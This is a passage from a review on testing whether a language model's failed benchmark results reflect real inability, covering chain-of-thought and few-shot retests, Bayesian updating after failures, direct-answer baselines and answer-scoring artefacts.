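Control prompts can help tell the cases apart. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Without Naming*, gave six open models definitions and asked for the word. They kept the words that a model had failed to produce in 21 attempts, and then gave it 20 more attempts under different conditions. The figures are for English:

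| Prompt for the 20 further attempts | Words recovered (%) |
|---|---|
| The same prompt again | 11.2 |
| The same prompt with the correct first letter | 61.6 |
| The same prompt with a wrong first letter | 4.8 |

In one case, Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" 21 times when the correct word was "unilateralism". When given the first letter, "u", it answered correctly in all 20 attempts.

A first letter narrows the choice of words, so Xia and colleagues checked how much it revealed. When they gave the models the first letter of an invented word, the models produced that word in none of 1,600 cases. When they gave the first letter of a real word that wasn't the answer, the models sometimes produced that word, but they produced the true answer two to three times as often when given its first letter. The model supplied the rest of the word in either case, but the researchers can't tell whether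 the letter helped it retrieve the word or search through known words for one that fitted.

They also asked the models to think step by step, without giving them a letter. This recovered 31 percentage points more of the English words than the same number of plain retries. The instruction also changes the output format, which makes the comparison less clean, but it contains no information about the missing word. The objection therefore applies much less to a zero-shot chain-of-thought prompt than to a prompt with demonstrations.

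Another approach is to measure how much the tester had to add. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define the complexity of a task T for a model θ as the length in bits of the shortest program P that uses the model and reaches a score of δ:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score(P_θ) ≥ δ }

The program may contain a compressed prompt, training examples or changes to the model. On GSM8K, the three base models initially scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, was enough to raise the largest, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. A working knowledge of English and arithmetic cannot fit in 545 bytes, so nearly all of the ability must have been in the model already.

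The method has limits as a test of fairness. It gives only an upper bound on program length, since a shorter program may exist, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to say how short is short enough. A small addition can also be very unfair, because the answers to 1,000 four-option questions fit in just 2,000 bits. The test therefore has to use questions that the added text doesn't cover.

### How much a failed retest should change the estimate

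Failures can't prove inability, but they can make it more likely, and Bayes' rule gives the amount. Let p be the probability, before the retest, that the model has the ability. Let d be the retest's detection rate, the probability that a model with the ability passes, and let f be the probability that a model without it passes anyway. After a failed retest, the probability that the ability is there is:

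P(ability | fail) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Suppose that p is 50%, that the retest detects the ability in 60% of models that have it, and that a model without the ability never passes. After a failure, the probability that the model has the ability is 0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) = 29%, so it may well have it. With a detection rate of 95%, that probability falls to 5%. These rates are illustrative. To measure a real detection rate, researchers need models that they already know have the hidden ability.

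The starting estimate matters as much as the retest:

| Probability before the retest | After one failure, d = 60% | After one failure, d = 95% | After three independent failures, d = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9% | 1% | 2% |
| 50% | 29% | 5% | 6% |
| 80% | 62% | 17% | 20% |

A researcher might start out 80% confident that a model has an ability if it already does well on similar tasks. If the model then fails one retest with a 60% detection rate, the researcher should still think it probably has the ability.

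The last column assumes that the retests fail independently. A model with the ability then fails all three with a probability of 0.4³ = 0.064, so three failures lower the probability that the model has the ability from 50% to 6%. But if all three fail for the same reason, the second and third add no evidence, and the probability stays at 29%, where it was after the first failure. For example, the scoring program may reject the model's answer format every time, or the model may refuse the topic with every prompt.

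Xia and colleagues' experiment shows that repeated failures can share a cause in practice. After 21 failures, 20 more attempts with the same prompt recovered only about one word in nine, while giving the model a single letter recovered most of them. Repeating a prompt is therefore much less useful than changing it, and the most useful change removes a different possible cause of failure. After a few-shot prompt fails, a researcher will usually learn more from a chain-of-thought prompt than from another set of demonstrations.

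Most real cases probably lie between full independence and a single shared cause. Suppose that a quarter of the models that have the ability face an obstacle that defeats every prompting style, and that each style independently works 80% of the time on the rest of these models. One retest then detects the ability in 0.75 × 0.8 = 60% of the models that have it, so the probability that a model has the ability after one failure is 29%, as before. After three failures it is about 20%. Further failures barely lower it, because it cannot fall below 0.25 / 1.25 = 20% until someone finds and removes the obstacle.

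The same rule applies to a pass:

P(ability | pass) = pd / [pd + (1 − p)f]

If the false-pass rate f is zero, a single pass proves that the model has the ability, while a failure doesn't rule it out. Suppose the probability that the model has the ability is 50% before the retest (p), and models with the ability pass 60% of the time (d). If f is 5%, a pass raises that probability to 92%. If the prompt gives away so much that models without the ability also pass 60% of the time, the probability stays at 50%, and the researcher has learned nothing from the retest.

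## Controlled comparisons: how far prompting style moves scores

Whether a 15-point gain in a retest is unusual depends on how much new prompts typically add on that kind of task. Researchers measure this by running the same models on the same questions under several prompting styles. Their results range from gains of more than 60 points to losses of more than 20. The change depends heavily on the type of task and on whether the model would have reasoned in writing without being prompted to.

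### Written reasoning and the type of task

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, pooled earlier results on chain-of-thought (CoT) prompts. They searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared CoT prompting with direct answering, in 1,218 experiments. CoT prompting raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as sorting a list of words, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with CoT prompting and 56.1 without it.

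Sprague and colleagues also ran their own tests, with 14 models on 20 datasets. These tests are less affected by the tendency to publish mainly successes. The researchers checked that the direct prompts made models answer near the start of the output, and they adapted the answer extraction to each model and dataset. The gain from a zero-shot chain-of-thought prompt reached 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, a harder mathematics benchmark. It was close to zero on questions about common sense, language understanding and reading. On MMLU, an exam-style benchmark with 57 subjects, as much as 95% of the total gain came from questions with an equals sign in either the question or the model's output.

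This is roughly what the theory of sequential computation predicts. Sprague and colleagues also separated setting up a formal problem, as equations or logical statements, from solving it. Written reasoning helped mainly with the solving. Models did better still when they only set the problem up and passed it to a solver program.

GPT-4 also seems to have gained from reasoning on questions with little or no mathematics. In *A comparison of chain-of-thought reasoning strategies across datasets and models*, Hebenstreit et al. (2024) tested six models in early 2023 on 198 questions about science, medicine and common knowledge. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, GPT-4 scored 0.71 when the prompt contained only the question and its options, 0.80 with "Let's think step by step" and 0.83 with a longer version of that sentence. The average over all six models rose only from 0.49 to 0.51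 with the shorter sentence. The test was small, with only 33 questions from each dataset.

In *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024) found that adding "Let's think step by step" to prompts had almost no effect on scores overall. They tested six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, with and without the phrase on 150 faultless questions from each of five reasoning benchmarks. The average change was 0%. The largest gain on any benchmark, for all models combined, was 2.78 points on NumGLUE, a set of arithmetic questions, and it was not statistically significant. Llama 3-70B lost 11 points on StrategyQA.

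This result need not contradict that of Kojima and colleagues, because the two experiments used different baselines. Vaugrante and colleagues told the models to write the final answer after a marker and did not forbid them to reason first. GPT-4o averaged 531 characters per response without the extra sentence and 931 with it, so it was often explaining its answers in both conditions. The experiment is good evidence that the sentence added little to the models' default behaviour, but much weaker evidence of how they would have scored without any written reasoning. The baseline can matter a great deal. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) report that the most accurate of 36 models gained 2.7 points from chain-of-thought over the answers it gave when told to show no working, and 16.0 points over answers that the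 researchers began for it and cut short after a few words.

### What demonstrations add

In Kojima and colleagues' 2022 tests, examples with written-out reasoning produced higher scores than just the instruction to think step by step. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether newer models still benefit from such examples. They ran open instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, on GSM8K and MATH. Every prompt told the model to reason step by step, so only the examples varied.

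Demonstrations initially seemed to help on GSM8K because they led the models to finish in a form that the scoring program could read. The program took the last number in the output as the answer, but the models often put their answer in a box, as instructed, and sometimes wrote other numbers after it. When Cheng and colleagues changed the program to look inside the box, the zero-shot prompt scored highest.

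They then tried several ways of choosing the demonstrations, such as taking the most complex solutions or the ones most similar to the test question. With the corrected scoring, none reliably beat the zero-shot prompt in the stronger models. Occasional gains on GSM8K were around 0.2 points, and nearly all the few-shot prompts did worse on MATH. Solutions written by more advanced models made better demonstrations than the standard ones, but they beat the zero-shot prompt only in some configurations. Replacing half the words in the demonstrations with "XXX" usually did little harm, which suggests that the models made little use of them.

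Demonstrations improved the accuracy of weaker or older models, including Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 2 7B. These models probably had trouble producing the intermediate steps on their own. A few-shot chain-of-thought prompt is therefore still worth trying on a small model after a zero-shot one has failed.

Results differ for direct answers, where the demonstrations contain no working. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on six datasets, with 200 questions from each. The model's average score rose only slightly, from 74.5% with no demonstrations to 76.9% with 100, 77.8% with 200 and 76.9% with 300. On elementary mathematics, 100 demonstrations raised the score from 54.5% to 62.5%, but on a reading test they lowered it from 90.0% to 88.5%.

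Demonstrations can produce much larger gains when models sort texts into categories, because the correct label depends on which categories the tester has in mind and where their boundaries lie. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026) covers 12 models and two such tasks, and reports that demonstrations added an average of 23.9 points when models labelled news by topic but only 3.4 points when they labelled legal text. Every model that improved on news improved less on legal text, so a large few-shot gain on one classification task is a poor guide to the gain on another.

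### Changes in leaderboard order

If a new prompt raised every model's score by the same amount, a leaderboard based on one prompt would still rank models correctly. Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, using six models and seven benchmarks from HELM, a widely used evaluation framework. They compared HELM's usual zero-shot prompt with four alternatives. One put the same instruction in a new layout, and another added a request for step-by-step reasoning. The other two used software to search for good demonstrations, and one of these also searched for better instructions.

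MedCalc-Bench shows the effect clearly. Each question gives a patient's notes and asks for a value that the model has to calculate from them. The last column adds up to three demonstrations, which the software chose by trying random combinations on separate questions:

| Model | HELM's prompt (%) | New layout (%) | Zero-shot chain-of-thought (%) | With chosen demonstrations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
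| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21.0 | 20.6 | 35.3 | 34.1 |
| o3-mini | 34.0 | 33.4 | 34.2 | 34.7 |
| GPT-4o | 18.8 | 15.7 | 26.6 | 27.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 15.8 | 17.0 | 26.3 | 25.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.3 | 9.9 | 22.5 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.7 | 11.5 | 20.8 | 22.7 |

Under HELM's prompt, Claude scored 13 points below o3-mini on medical calculation. As a reasoning model, o3-mini works through a problem whatever the prompt. When Claude also wrote out its steps, it scored 35.3%, just above o3-mini's best score of 34.7%. The margins of error are about 3 points either way, so the retest shows that the two models are about equal. Most of Claude's errors remain unexplained, since it still got almost two thirds of the questions wrong.

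Across all models and benchmarks, the average score was 60.5% with HELM's prompt, 61.4% with the new layout and 66.2% with chain-of-thought. The most elaborate prompts reached only 66.3%. Most of the gain came from asking for reasoning, which is also the easiest change to make.

When Aali and colleagues gave each model its best prompt, the models' ranking changed on five of the seven benchmarks. On GSM8K, GPT-4o rose from 81.1% to 90.7% and overtook Gemini 2.0 Flash, which stayed at about 84%, a difference well outside the margins of error. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Claude went from 0.8 points behind o3-mini to 2.2 points ahead, but that change could be chance. Better prompts can also widen the gap between models. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, o3-mini's lead over Claude grew from 0.6 to 4.3 points.

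Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization before Evaluation*, went further and had software rewrite the prompt separately for each model. They tested five models from 2024, whose names they withheld, on three public benchmarks and five sets of business tasks. They measured how well the old and new rankings agreed with Kendall's tau, which compares every possible pair of models:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

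A tau of 1 means the order stayed the same, and −1 means it reversed. Five models form ten pairs, so one swap between neighbours lowers tau from 1 to 0.8. After the software had rewritten the instructions, tau averaged 0.23 over the eight tasks, so only about six pairs in ten kept their order. Tau was highest, at 0.95, for sorting requests made to a digital assistant and lowest, at −0.40, for answering questions as a company consultant. On GSM8K, an open model with 8 billion parameters moved into first place.

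Sadjoli and colleagues conclude that a company should tune the prompt for each model before choosing one. This is sensible advice for a buyer, who will use the model with a tuned prompt. The results are weaker evidence about capability, because the sample is small, each optimization ran only once, and models with similar scores can swap ranks by chance. Some scores fell after optimization, so the software did not always find a better prompt. The study included no reasoning models.

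Rankings can also change when the prompting style stays the same. In *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) ran 11 models on MMLU and varied details such as the order of the options, the symbols that label them and the scoring method. Models moved by up to eight places. Yi-6B fell from third to ninth on three subjects when the researchers shuffled the options. A change in rank after a retest is therefore weak evidence that the new prompting style revealed an ability, unless the scores also changed clearly.

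### A task on which the styles hardly differ

*Qiskit QuantumKatas* (Cruz-Benito and Faro, 2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 350 quantum programming exercises by running the code they wrote. On average, the models solved 55.4% of the exercises with the standard zero-shot prompt, 56.7% with one demonstration, 57.8% with five and 56.3% with a chain-of-thought prompt. These differences are small for a task that seems likely to benefit from prompting help, since it requires several steps and unfamiliar conventions. Individual models' best scores ranged from 32.3% to 83.1%, so the choice of model mattered far more than the prompting style.

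Wording made more difference than style. A detailed zero-shot prompt, which told the models which software components to load and which version to write for, lowered the average to 50.8%. Cruz-Benito and Faro suspect that these instructions conflicted with patterns the models had learned in training. If a researcher had started from the detailed prompt and retested with five demonstrations, the average would have risen by 7 points, mostly from dropping the detailed instructions.

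Prompting style moved some models' scores by more than the averages. Chain-of-thought was the best style for three models, beating each one's next best prompt by 3 to 4 points, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 11.1 points lower with it than with its best other prompt. That comparison somewhat exaggerates the harm because it compares one prompt with the best of six. Part of the loss also came from coding errors that had little to do with quantum computing. The models' code referred to undefined names 245 times with the chain-of-thought prompt, compared with 61 times with five demonstrations, perhaps because the models lost track of their code while switching between explaining and programming.

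The demonstrations came only from introductory exercises, so that they wouldn't reveal the algorithms needed for the harder ones. This makes the comparison a fair test of whether the models could already program, but demonstrations closer to each exercise would probably have raised scores more.

### When reasoning lowers scores

The clearest evidence of harm from chain-of-thought comes from tasks on medical records. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks in nine languages, such as classifying a patient's notes or extracting the medical events they describe. One prompt asked for the answer alone, and the other asked the model to work step by step first. With the step-by-step prompt, 82 models did worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 1.6 points, DeepSeek-R1 lost 2.1 and GPT-4o lost 3.5, while weaker models tended to lose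 more. The other 13 models improved by at most 2.2 points.

Wu and colleagues reworded the prompts in four ways for four strong open models and found the same direction of effect each time. The loss was larger when the reasoning was longer, and smaller when the reasoning stayed close to the medical terms in the record. One possible reason is that longer reasoning gives the model more chances to add or omit a detail, while the task only requires finding what the record says. Unusable outputs may also account for some of the loss in weaker models. For one analysis, the researchers kept only models that gave valid responses more than 90% of the time with the chain-of-thought prompt, which implies that others did not.

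MedCalc-Bench also uses patients' notes, yet written reasoning raised Claude's score there by 14 points. The subject matter is therefore a poor guide to whether reasoning will help. A better guide is whether the model has to calculate something from the notes or only locate and label it.

Chain-of-thought prompting may lower scores on some tasks because they depend on patterns that are hard to put into words. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, looked for such tasks in psychology and chose six on which people do worse when they deliberate. One uses an artificial grammar, a set of hidden rules for stringing letters together. People see strings that follow the rules and then judge whether new strings do too. According to *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), people usually do well by intuition, but do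 worse when asked to explain their reasoning.

Language models showed a weakness similar to people's. According to *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, chain-of-thought prompts lowered scores on artificial grammars, visual recognition and learning categories that have exceptions. The effects on the other three tasks were mixed. The parallel with people can help identify tasks where reasoning might hurt, but it doesn't show that the cause is the same. A model retested with a chain-of-thought prompt can therefore fail at something it can do when it answers directly.

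### When demonstrations lower scores

Demonstrations can lower scores, possibly by discouraging a model from reasoning. *DeepSEA* (2026), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, compares zero-shot prompts with prompts that contain three demonstrations. Scores on mathematics and science were notably worse with the demonstrations, which showed only questions and final answers. *DeepSEA* hypothesizes that the models copied this format and answered directly, whereas the zero-shot prompt left them free to work through the problem. This explanation fits Cheng and colleagues' results, in which demonstrations that included reasoning made little difference to strong models.

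Few-shot prompts can lower the accuracy of reasoning models too. *Absurd World* (2026) tests whether models can reason about everyday situations when the usual rules no longer apply. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 answered every question correctly with the zero-shot prompt. With few-shot prompts, its accuracy fell to between 88% and 98%, depending on the rules. A perfect score can only fall, so a small drop would mean little, but a 12-point drop is hard to dismiss.

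In the same test, Claude 3.5 Haiku fell from 89% to 67% under one set of rules, while Qwen2.5-72B remained nearly perfect. Llama 3.3 70B also did worse with demonstrations on both the news and the legal texts in *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*. Neither Claude 3.5 Haiku nor Llama 3.3 70B is a reasoning model, so the problem isn't confined to that type. When adding demonstrations lowers a score, the zero-shot score is the better estimate of what the model can do.

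### Effect sizes for newer models

*Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best recent evidence on written reasoning. Its benchmark has 967 questions that each combine four steps, at least one of them mathematical. To answer one question, the model has to identify the author of *Candida* (George Bernard Shaw) and his home country (Ireland), calculate how many three-person committees can be formed from seven people (35), and name the party founded in that country that many years before 1968 (Fine Gael, in 1933).

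The researchers asked for either the answer letter alone or step-by-step reasoning followed by the letter. Guessing would give 25%:

| Model | Direct answer (%) | Zero-shot chain-of-thought (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.2 | 70.8 | +21.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.4 | 73.1 | +17.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 44.9 | 72.6 | +27.7 |
| Qwen3-Max | 49.0 | 72.1 | +23.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.0 | 59.6 | +19.5 |
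| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 75.9 | 72.7 | −3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.8 | 54.6 | −8.2 |

Telling the ordinary Llama model to think step by step raised its score by almost 20 points. The same instruction brought no improvement for the Llama model that DeepSeek trained further on R1's written reasoning, which had already scored 36 points higher than the ordinary version when asked for a direct answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score moved sharply against the trend.

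Gu and colleagues also asked each of the four steps as a separate question. When a model answered all four correctly, chain-of-thought raised its accuracy on the combined question by 21.9 points on average. When it got three of the four wrong, the gain disappeared. Chain-of-thought helped models combine facts they knew but could not supply facts they didn't know, so a failed retest on such questions may point to missing knowledge.

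Demonstrations can still make a large difference to very recent models if the task is new to them. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) tested models including GPT-6.1-Terra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus on a task where fruit names stand for points in a network and the model has to name the one two steps to the right. The researchers asked for a single word and turned reasoning off or set it to low. The stronger models improved substantially as the number of demonstrations rose from 0 to 32, and GPT-6.1-Terra passed 80%. The arrangement of the fruit is arbitrary, so the models could not have memorised it and would be expected to learn from demonstrations.

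The gains are smaller on everyday questions. In *Prompting Science Report 2*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) found that asking for step-by-step reasoning modestly improved the average performance of models without built-in reasoning, but also made their answers more variable. Reasoning models gained very little and took 20% to 80% longer. Researchers often can't compare the newest flagship models with and without reasoning because, as Ariel and colleagues note, these models no longer let users switch it off.

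The following figures are rough expectations for a retest, and single models can fall well outside them:

| Task | Model | Change in prompt | Likely effect | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several steps, including calculation | Answers directly when asked | Add written reasoning | Gain of about 10 to 30 points | Aali and colleagues; Gu and colleagues |
| Several steps, including calculation | Reasoning model | Add an instruction to reason | Between −3 and +1 points | Aali and colleagues; Gu and colleagues |
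| Common sense or reading | Instruction-tuned | Add written reasoning | About 1 point or less | Sprague and colleagues |
| Finding or labelling details in medical records | Strong models of either type | Add written reasoning | Loss of about 2 to 4 points | Wu and colleagues |
| Quantum programming | Mixed | Any change of style | About 2 points on average | Cruz-Benito and Faro |
| Mathematics with written reasoning | Strong instruction-tuned | Add demonstrations | No reliable gain | Cheng and colleagues |
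| Sorting texts into categories | Mixed | Add demonstrations | Average gain of 3 to 24 points | *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* |

A retester can use these figures to judge whether a result is unusual. If a model gains 20 points on a calculation task when it writes out its steps instead of answering directly, the prompt probably caused the low first score. If the same change added 20 points on a reading test, the gain would be so unusual that the retester should check the outputs for a scoring problem before concluding that the model has a hidden ability.

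## Errors in the comparison: baselines, answer scoring and chance

An unusual gain in a retest, or no gain, can come from how the researcher set up the comparison. The model may already write out its reasoning in the direct answers, or the scoring program may reject correct answers in one prompting style and accept them in another. A difference of a few points may also be due to chance, especially if the researcher tried many prompts and reported the best result.

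### Direct answers that contain reasoning

Researchers usually try to get direct answers by asking for the answer alone, but many models write out their working anyway. Ariel and colleagues examined 20 published comparisons and found that in 16 of them nothing prevented this. In their own tests, they told a Qwen model to give only the final answer to a problem about dividing 10 by 2/3. The model first explained that dividing by a fraction means multiplying by its reciprocal, and used 84 tokens in its reply.

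They measured the effect on 29 open models with up to 35 billion parameters, using two kinds of direct answer. For a requested answer, they told the model to give its final answer without any working. For a forced answer, they used the same prompt but also wrote the start of the model's reply, up to the opening of the box for the answer. They stopped the model after at most 16 tokens, which left no room for reasoning. They compared both kinds with a zero-shot chain-of-thought prompt on the same questions, and repeated everything under 24 randomly chosen variations of wording and layout.

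The researchers counted a requested answer as long if it ran past 16 tokens, and called a model's share of long answers w. On average, w was 43% on both GSM8K and MATH-500 (a set of competition mathematics problems) and 32% on BIG-Bench Hard. Individual models ranged from 0% to 100% on GSM8K. Length is only a rough sign of reasoning, so the researchers had another language model read a sample of 2,525 answers. It found a reasoning step in at most 1% of the short answers, but in 63% of the long ones on GSM8K and 68% on MATH-500. Most of the other long answers only added text, such as a restatement of the question.

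This unrequested reasoning improved the answers. On the MATH-500 questions that models answered at length, 38.0% of the requested answers were correct, compared with 17.7% when the models were forced to answer at once and 46.9% with the chain-of-thought prompt.

The gains of 2.7 and 16.0 points in the previous section came from Qwen4-Max, the most accurate model. It is a commercial flagship, and Ariel and colleagues ran it with its built-in reasoning switched off. On MATH-500, 79% of its requested answers were long, and every long answer in the sample contained a reasoning step. The model was therefore already reasoning in writing on most of these problems, so the 2.7-point gain over requested answers, seen alone, could lead a researcher to conclude wrongly that it hardly needs written reasoning for them.

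### A correction and its limits

Ariel and colleagues propose a simple way to predict one gain from the other. Let C be a model's accuracy with the chain-of-thought prompt, F its accuracy with forced answers and R its accuracy with requested answers. Suppose that long requested answers are as accurate as chain-of-thought answers and short ones are as accurate as forced answers. Then R is a weighted average of the two:

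R ≈ wC + (1 − w)F

Subtracting both sides from C gives the expected gain over requested answers:

C − R ≈ (1 − w)(C − F)

For Qwen4-Max, w is 0.79 and C − F is 16.0 points, so the formula predicts a gain of 0.21 × 16.0 = 3.4 points, close to the observed 2.7. Counting long answers requires no answer key, and 50 questions were enough for a good estimate of w on the mathematics benchmarks.

Three larger open models show when the formula works. The scores are for GSM8K and count a correct answer in any format:

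| Model | w (%) | Requested (%) | Forced (%) | Chain-of-thought (%) | Gain over requested | Gain over forced | Predicted gain over requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.3 | 56.5 | 56.2 | 96.8 | 40.4 | 40.6 | 40.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41.4 | 56.4 | 34.5 | 95.1 | 38.8 | 60.6 | 35.5 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 0.3 | 40.2 | 51.2 | 97.0 | 56.8 | 45.8 | 45.7 |

The Mistral and Llama models did equally well when asked for the answer alone, but Llama often wrote out its reasoning anyway, while Mistral almost never did. Llama therefore lost 22 points when it had to answer at once. The formula predicts both models' gains fairly well. It fails for the Qwen model, which wrote almost no working but scored 11 points higher when the researchers started its reply for it. Starting a reply can evidently change how a model answers, so forced answers don't isolate the effect of reasoning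 either.

The choice of baseline also changed which models seemed to benefit most. Ariel and colleagues took every pair of models and asked which one gained more from the chain-of-thought prompt. They then counted the pairs for which the gain over forced answers gave a different result from the gain over requested answers, with and without the correction:

| Benchmark and scoring | Pairs | Different result, uncorrected | Different result, corrected |
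|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, required format only | 406 | 84 | 24 |
| GSM8K, required format only | 406 | 83 | 48 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, required format only | 378 | 68 | 70 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, any format | 378 | 85 | 47 |
| HotpotQA, any format | 406 | 84 | 88 |

The correction worked well on MATH-500 and partly on GSM8K. On BIG-Bench Hard, it helped only when the scoring ignored format, because many short answers were correct but weren't boxed. It didn't help on HotpotQA, where questions combine facts from several Wikipedia passages. Many of its correct answers are long names, so a long answer is a poor sign of reasoning. Chain-of-thought also added very little on HotpotQA, so even small differences between the baselines could change which of two models ranked higher.

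Requested answers depend heavily on the prompt's wording. Every GSM8K answer was long when the prompt didn't mention working, and a third were still long when it told the models not to show working "under any circumstances". Average forced accuracy stayed between 22.8% and 25.1% across the six wordings tested.

The right baseline for a retest depends on what the researcher wants to know. To find out whether the original prompt limited the model's score, the researcher should compare the new score with the score under that prompt, whether or not the model reasoned. Forced answers are better evidence of how much the model can do without writing. In both cases, a small gain from a chain-of-thought prompt is weak evidence about the value of written reasoning until the researcher has checked how long the direct answers were.

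### Demonstrations that stop a model from reasoning

Hidden reasoning can also reverse the apparent effect of a few-shot prompt. Ariel and colleagues put five GSM8K questions, each followed only by its answer, before the test question. These demonstrations lowered accuracy by an average of 5.67 points when measured with requested answers, but raised it by 2.87 points when measured with forced answers.

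The demonstrations reduced the share of requested answers that were long from 43.7% to 4.0%. This supports the explanation in *DeepSEA* that answer-only examples discourage models from writing out their working. When answers were forced, the models couldn't reason in writing even without demonstrations, so the demonstrations couldn't reduce their written reasoning.

On its own, the 5.67-point loss could easily be misread as evidence that solved examples confuse models on arithmetic. To avoid this mistake, researchers can retest with demonstrations that include reasoning, or compare the lengths of the outputs before interpreting the loss.

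### Correct answers that count as wrong

Answer-only demonstrations raised the requested score on BIG-Bench Hard by 21.72 points, almost entirely by improving the formatting of answers. The share of answers in the required box rose from 56.0% to 99.0%, and when Ariel and colleagues also accepted correct answers outside the box, the gain shrank to 1.42 points.

The Qwen3.5 model in the table above had the same problem on GSM8K. When asked for a direct answer, it usually wrote the number without the box. It scored 11.4% when only boxed answers counted and 40.2% when answers in any format did. With the chain-of-thought prompt it nearly always used the box, so the strict rule inflated the gain from 56.8 points to 85.4. To check the lenient rule, three of the researchers read 215 answers from GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard that it had accepted and the strict rule had rejected. They judged 98.1% of them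 correct.

Scoring can also make a model look more sensitive to wording than it is. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 versions of each prompt that differed in wording and layout, such as whether the options had letters or numbers. They scored most of the benchmarks twice. First they used the usual rules, which compare option probabilities or extract an answer from the text. Then they had another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judge whether each response matched the correct answer.

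Under the usual scoring rules, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the prompt, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the language model as judge, Gemma 2's accuracy averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of about half a point. The ranking of the four open models also became much more stable across prompts. The average correlation between rankings, where 1 means an identical order, rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

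Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from rigid scoring. On NarrativeQA, which asks questions about stories, the usual rule measures word overlap, so "Fifty years" gets half marks when the reference answer is "50 years". On MATH, the usual rule already accepted equivalent expressions, and scores were about as stable under it as with the judge. The multiple-choice result is harder to interpret, because the method of answering changed along with the scoring. Under the usual rule, the program compared the probabilities of the options, while the judge read text that the model had written. One of the prompts required answers in the form "I have chosen option B", and a model about to write that sentence may give "B" a low probability as the next word.

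Their study also covers only paraphrases, so it doesn't show that demonstrations or written reasoning make little difference. The gains on calculation tasks in the previous section are too large and consistent for scoring to explain. The study does show that a researcher should try a better scoring rule on the original outputs before trying a new prompt, because if the score rises, the model had already given the right answers.

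Better scoring doesn't remove every effect of wording. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of models and converted all answers to option letters, so that "1" and "A" counted as the same choice. For each question, it calculated the share of prompt versions that produced the model's most common answer. On questions with a fixed correct answer, this share averaged 0.94 for paraphrased instructions, 0.87 for changed layouts, 0.83 for changed option labels and 0.485 for reordered options. The last figure is surprisingly low. If the paper compared letters rather than the text of the options, it would count some correct answers as inconsistent, since reordering moves the correct option to a new letter.

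### The same low score under every prompt

Scoring and other settings normally stay fixed in a retest, so a fault in one of them can make every prompting style fail. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, had this problem with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model that scored 38.5% on GSM8K in their tests, compared with about 85% in published results. They suspected the prompt and tried three formats on 100 questions: their own prompt, the question alone, and DeepSeek's official format, which asks for reasoning followed by a boxed answer. The model scored between 38% and 44% with all three.

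With 100 questions, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the test could have missed a modest effect of format. It does rule out format as the main reason for a gap of more than 40 points. Jia and Mu attribute the gap to their use of greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token. The published results used random sampling at a temperature of 0.6, which sometimes selects less probable tokens. This explanation is plausible but untested, since they report no run at that temperature.

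Results from Ariel and colleagues give some reason for doubt. They ran eight models with built-in reasoning on GSM8K, also with greedy decoding, and their accuracy averaged 84.6%. However, these were different models, and the researchers had left out a ninth because it reached the 30,720-token output limit in 83% of trial runs. Greedy decoding may therefore suit some reasoning models much better than others.

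A short output limit can have a similar effect, because it cuts a model off before it reaches an answer. When Ariel and colleagues cut the eight models' outputs at 3,072 tokens, average accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 85.5% to 51.7%. Jia and Mu could run the same 100 questions at temperature 0.6 and read some of the wrong outputs to see whether they contain bad arithmetic, break off early or give a correct answer that the program missed. Without these checks, the three low scores count as one failure with an unknown cause and are weak evidence that the model can't do the problems.

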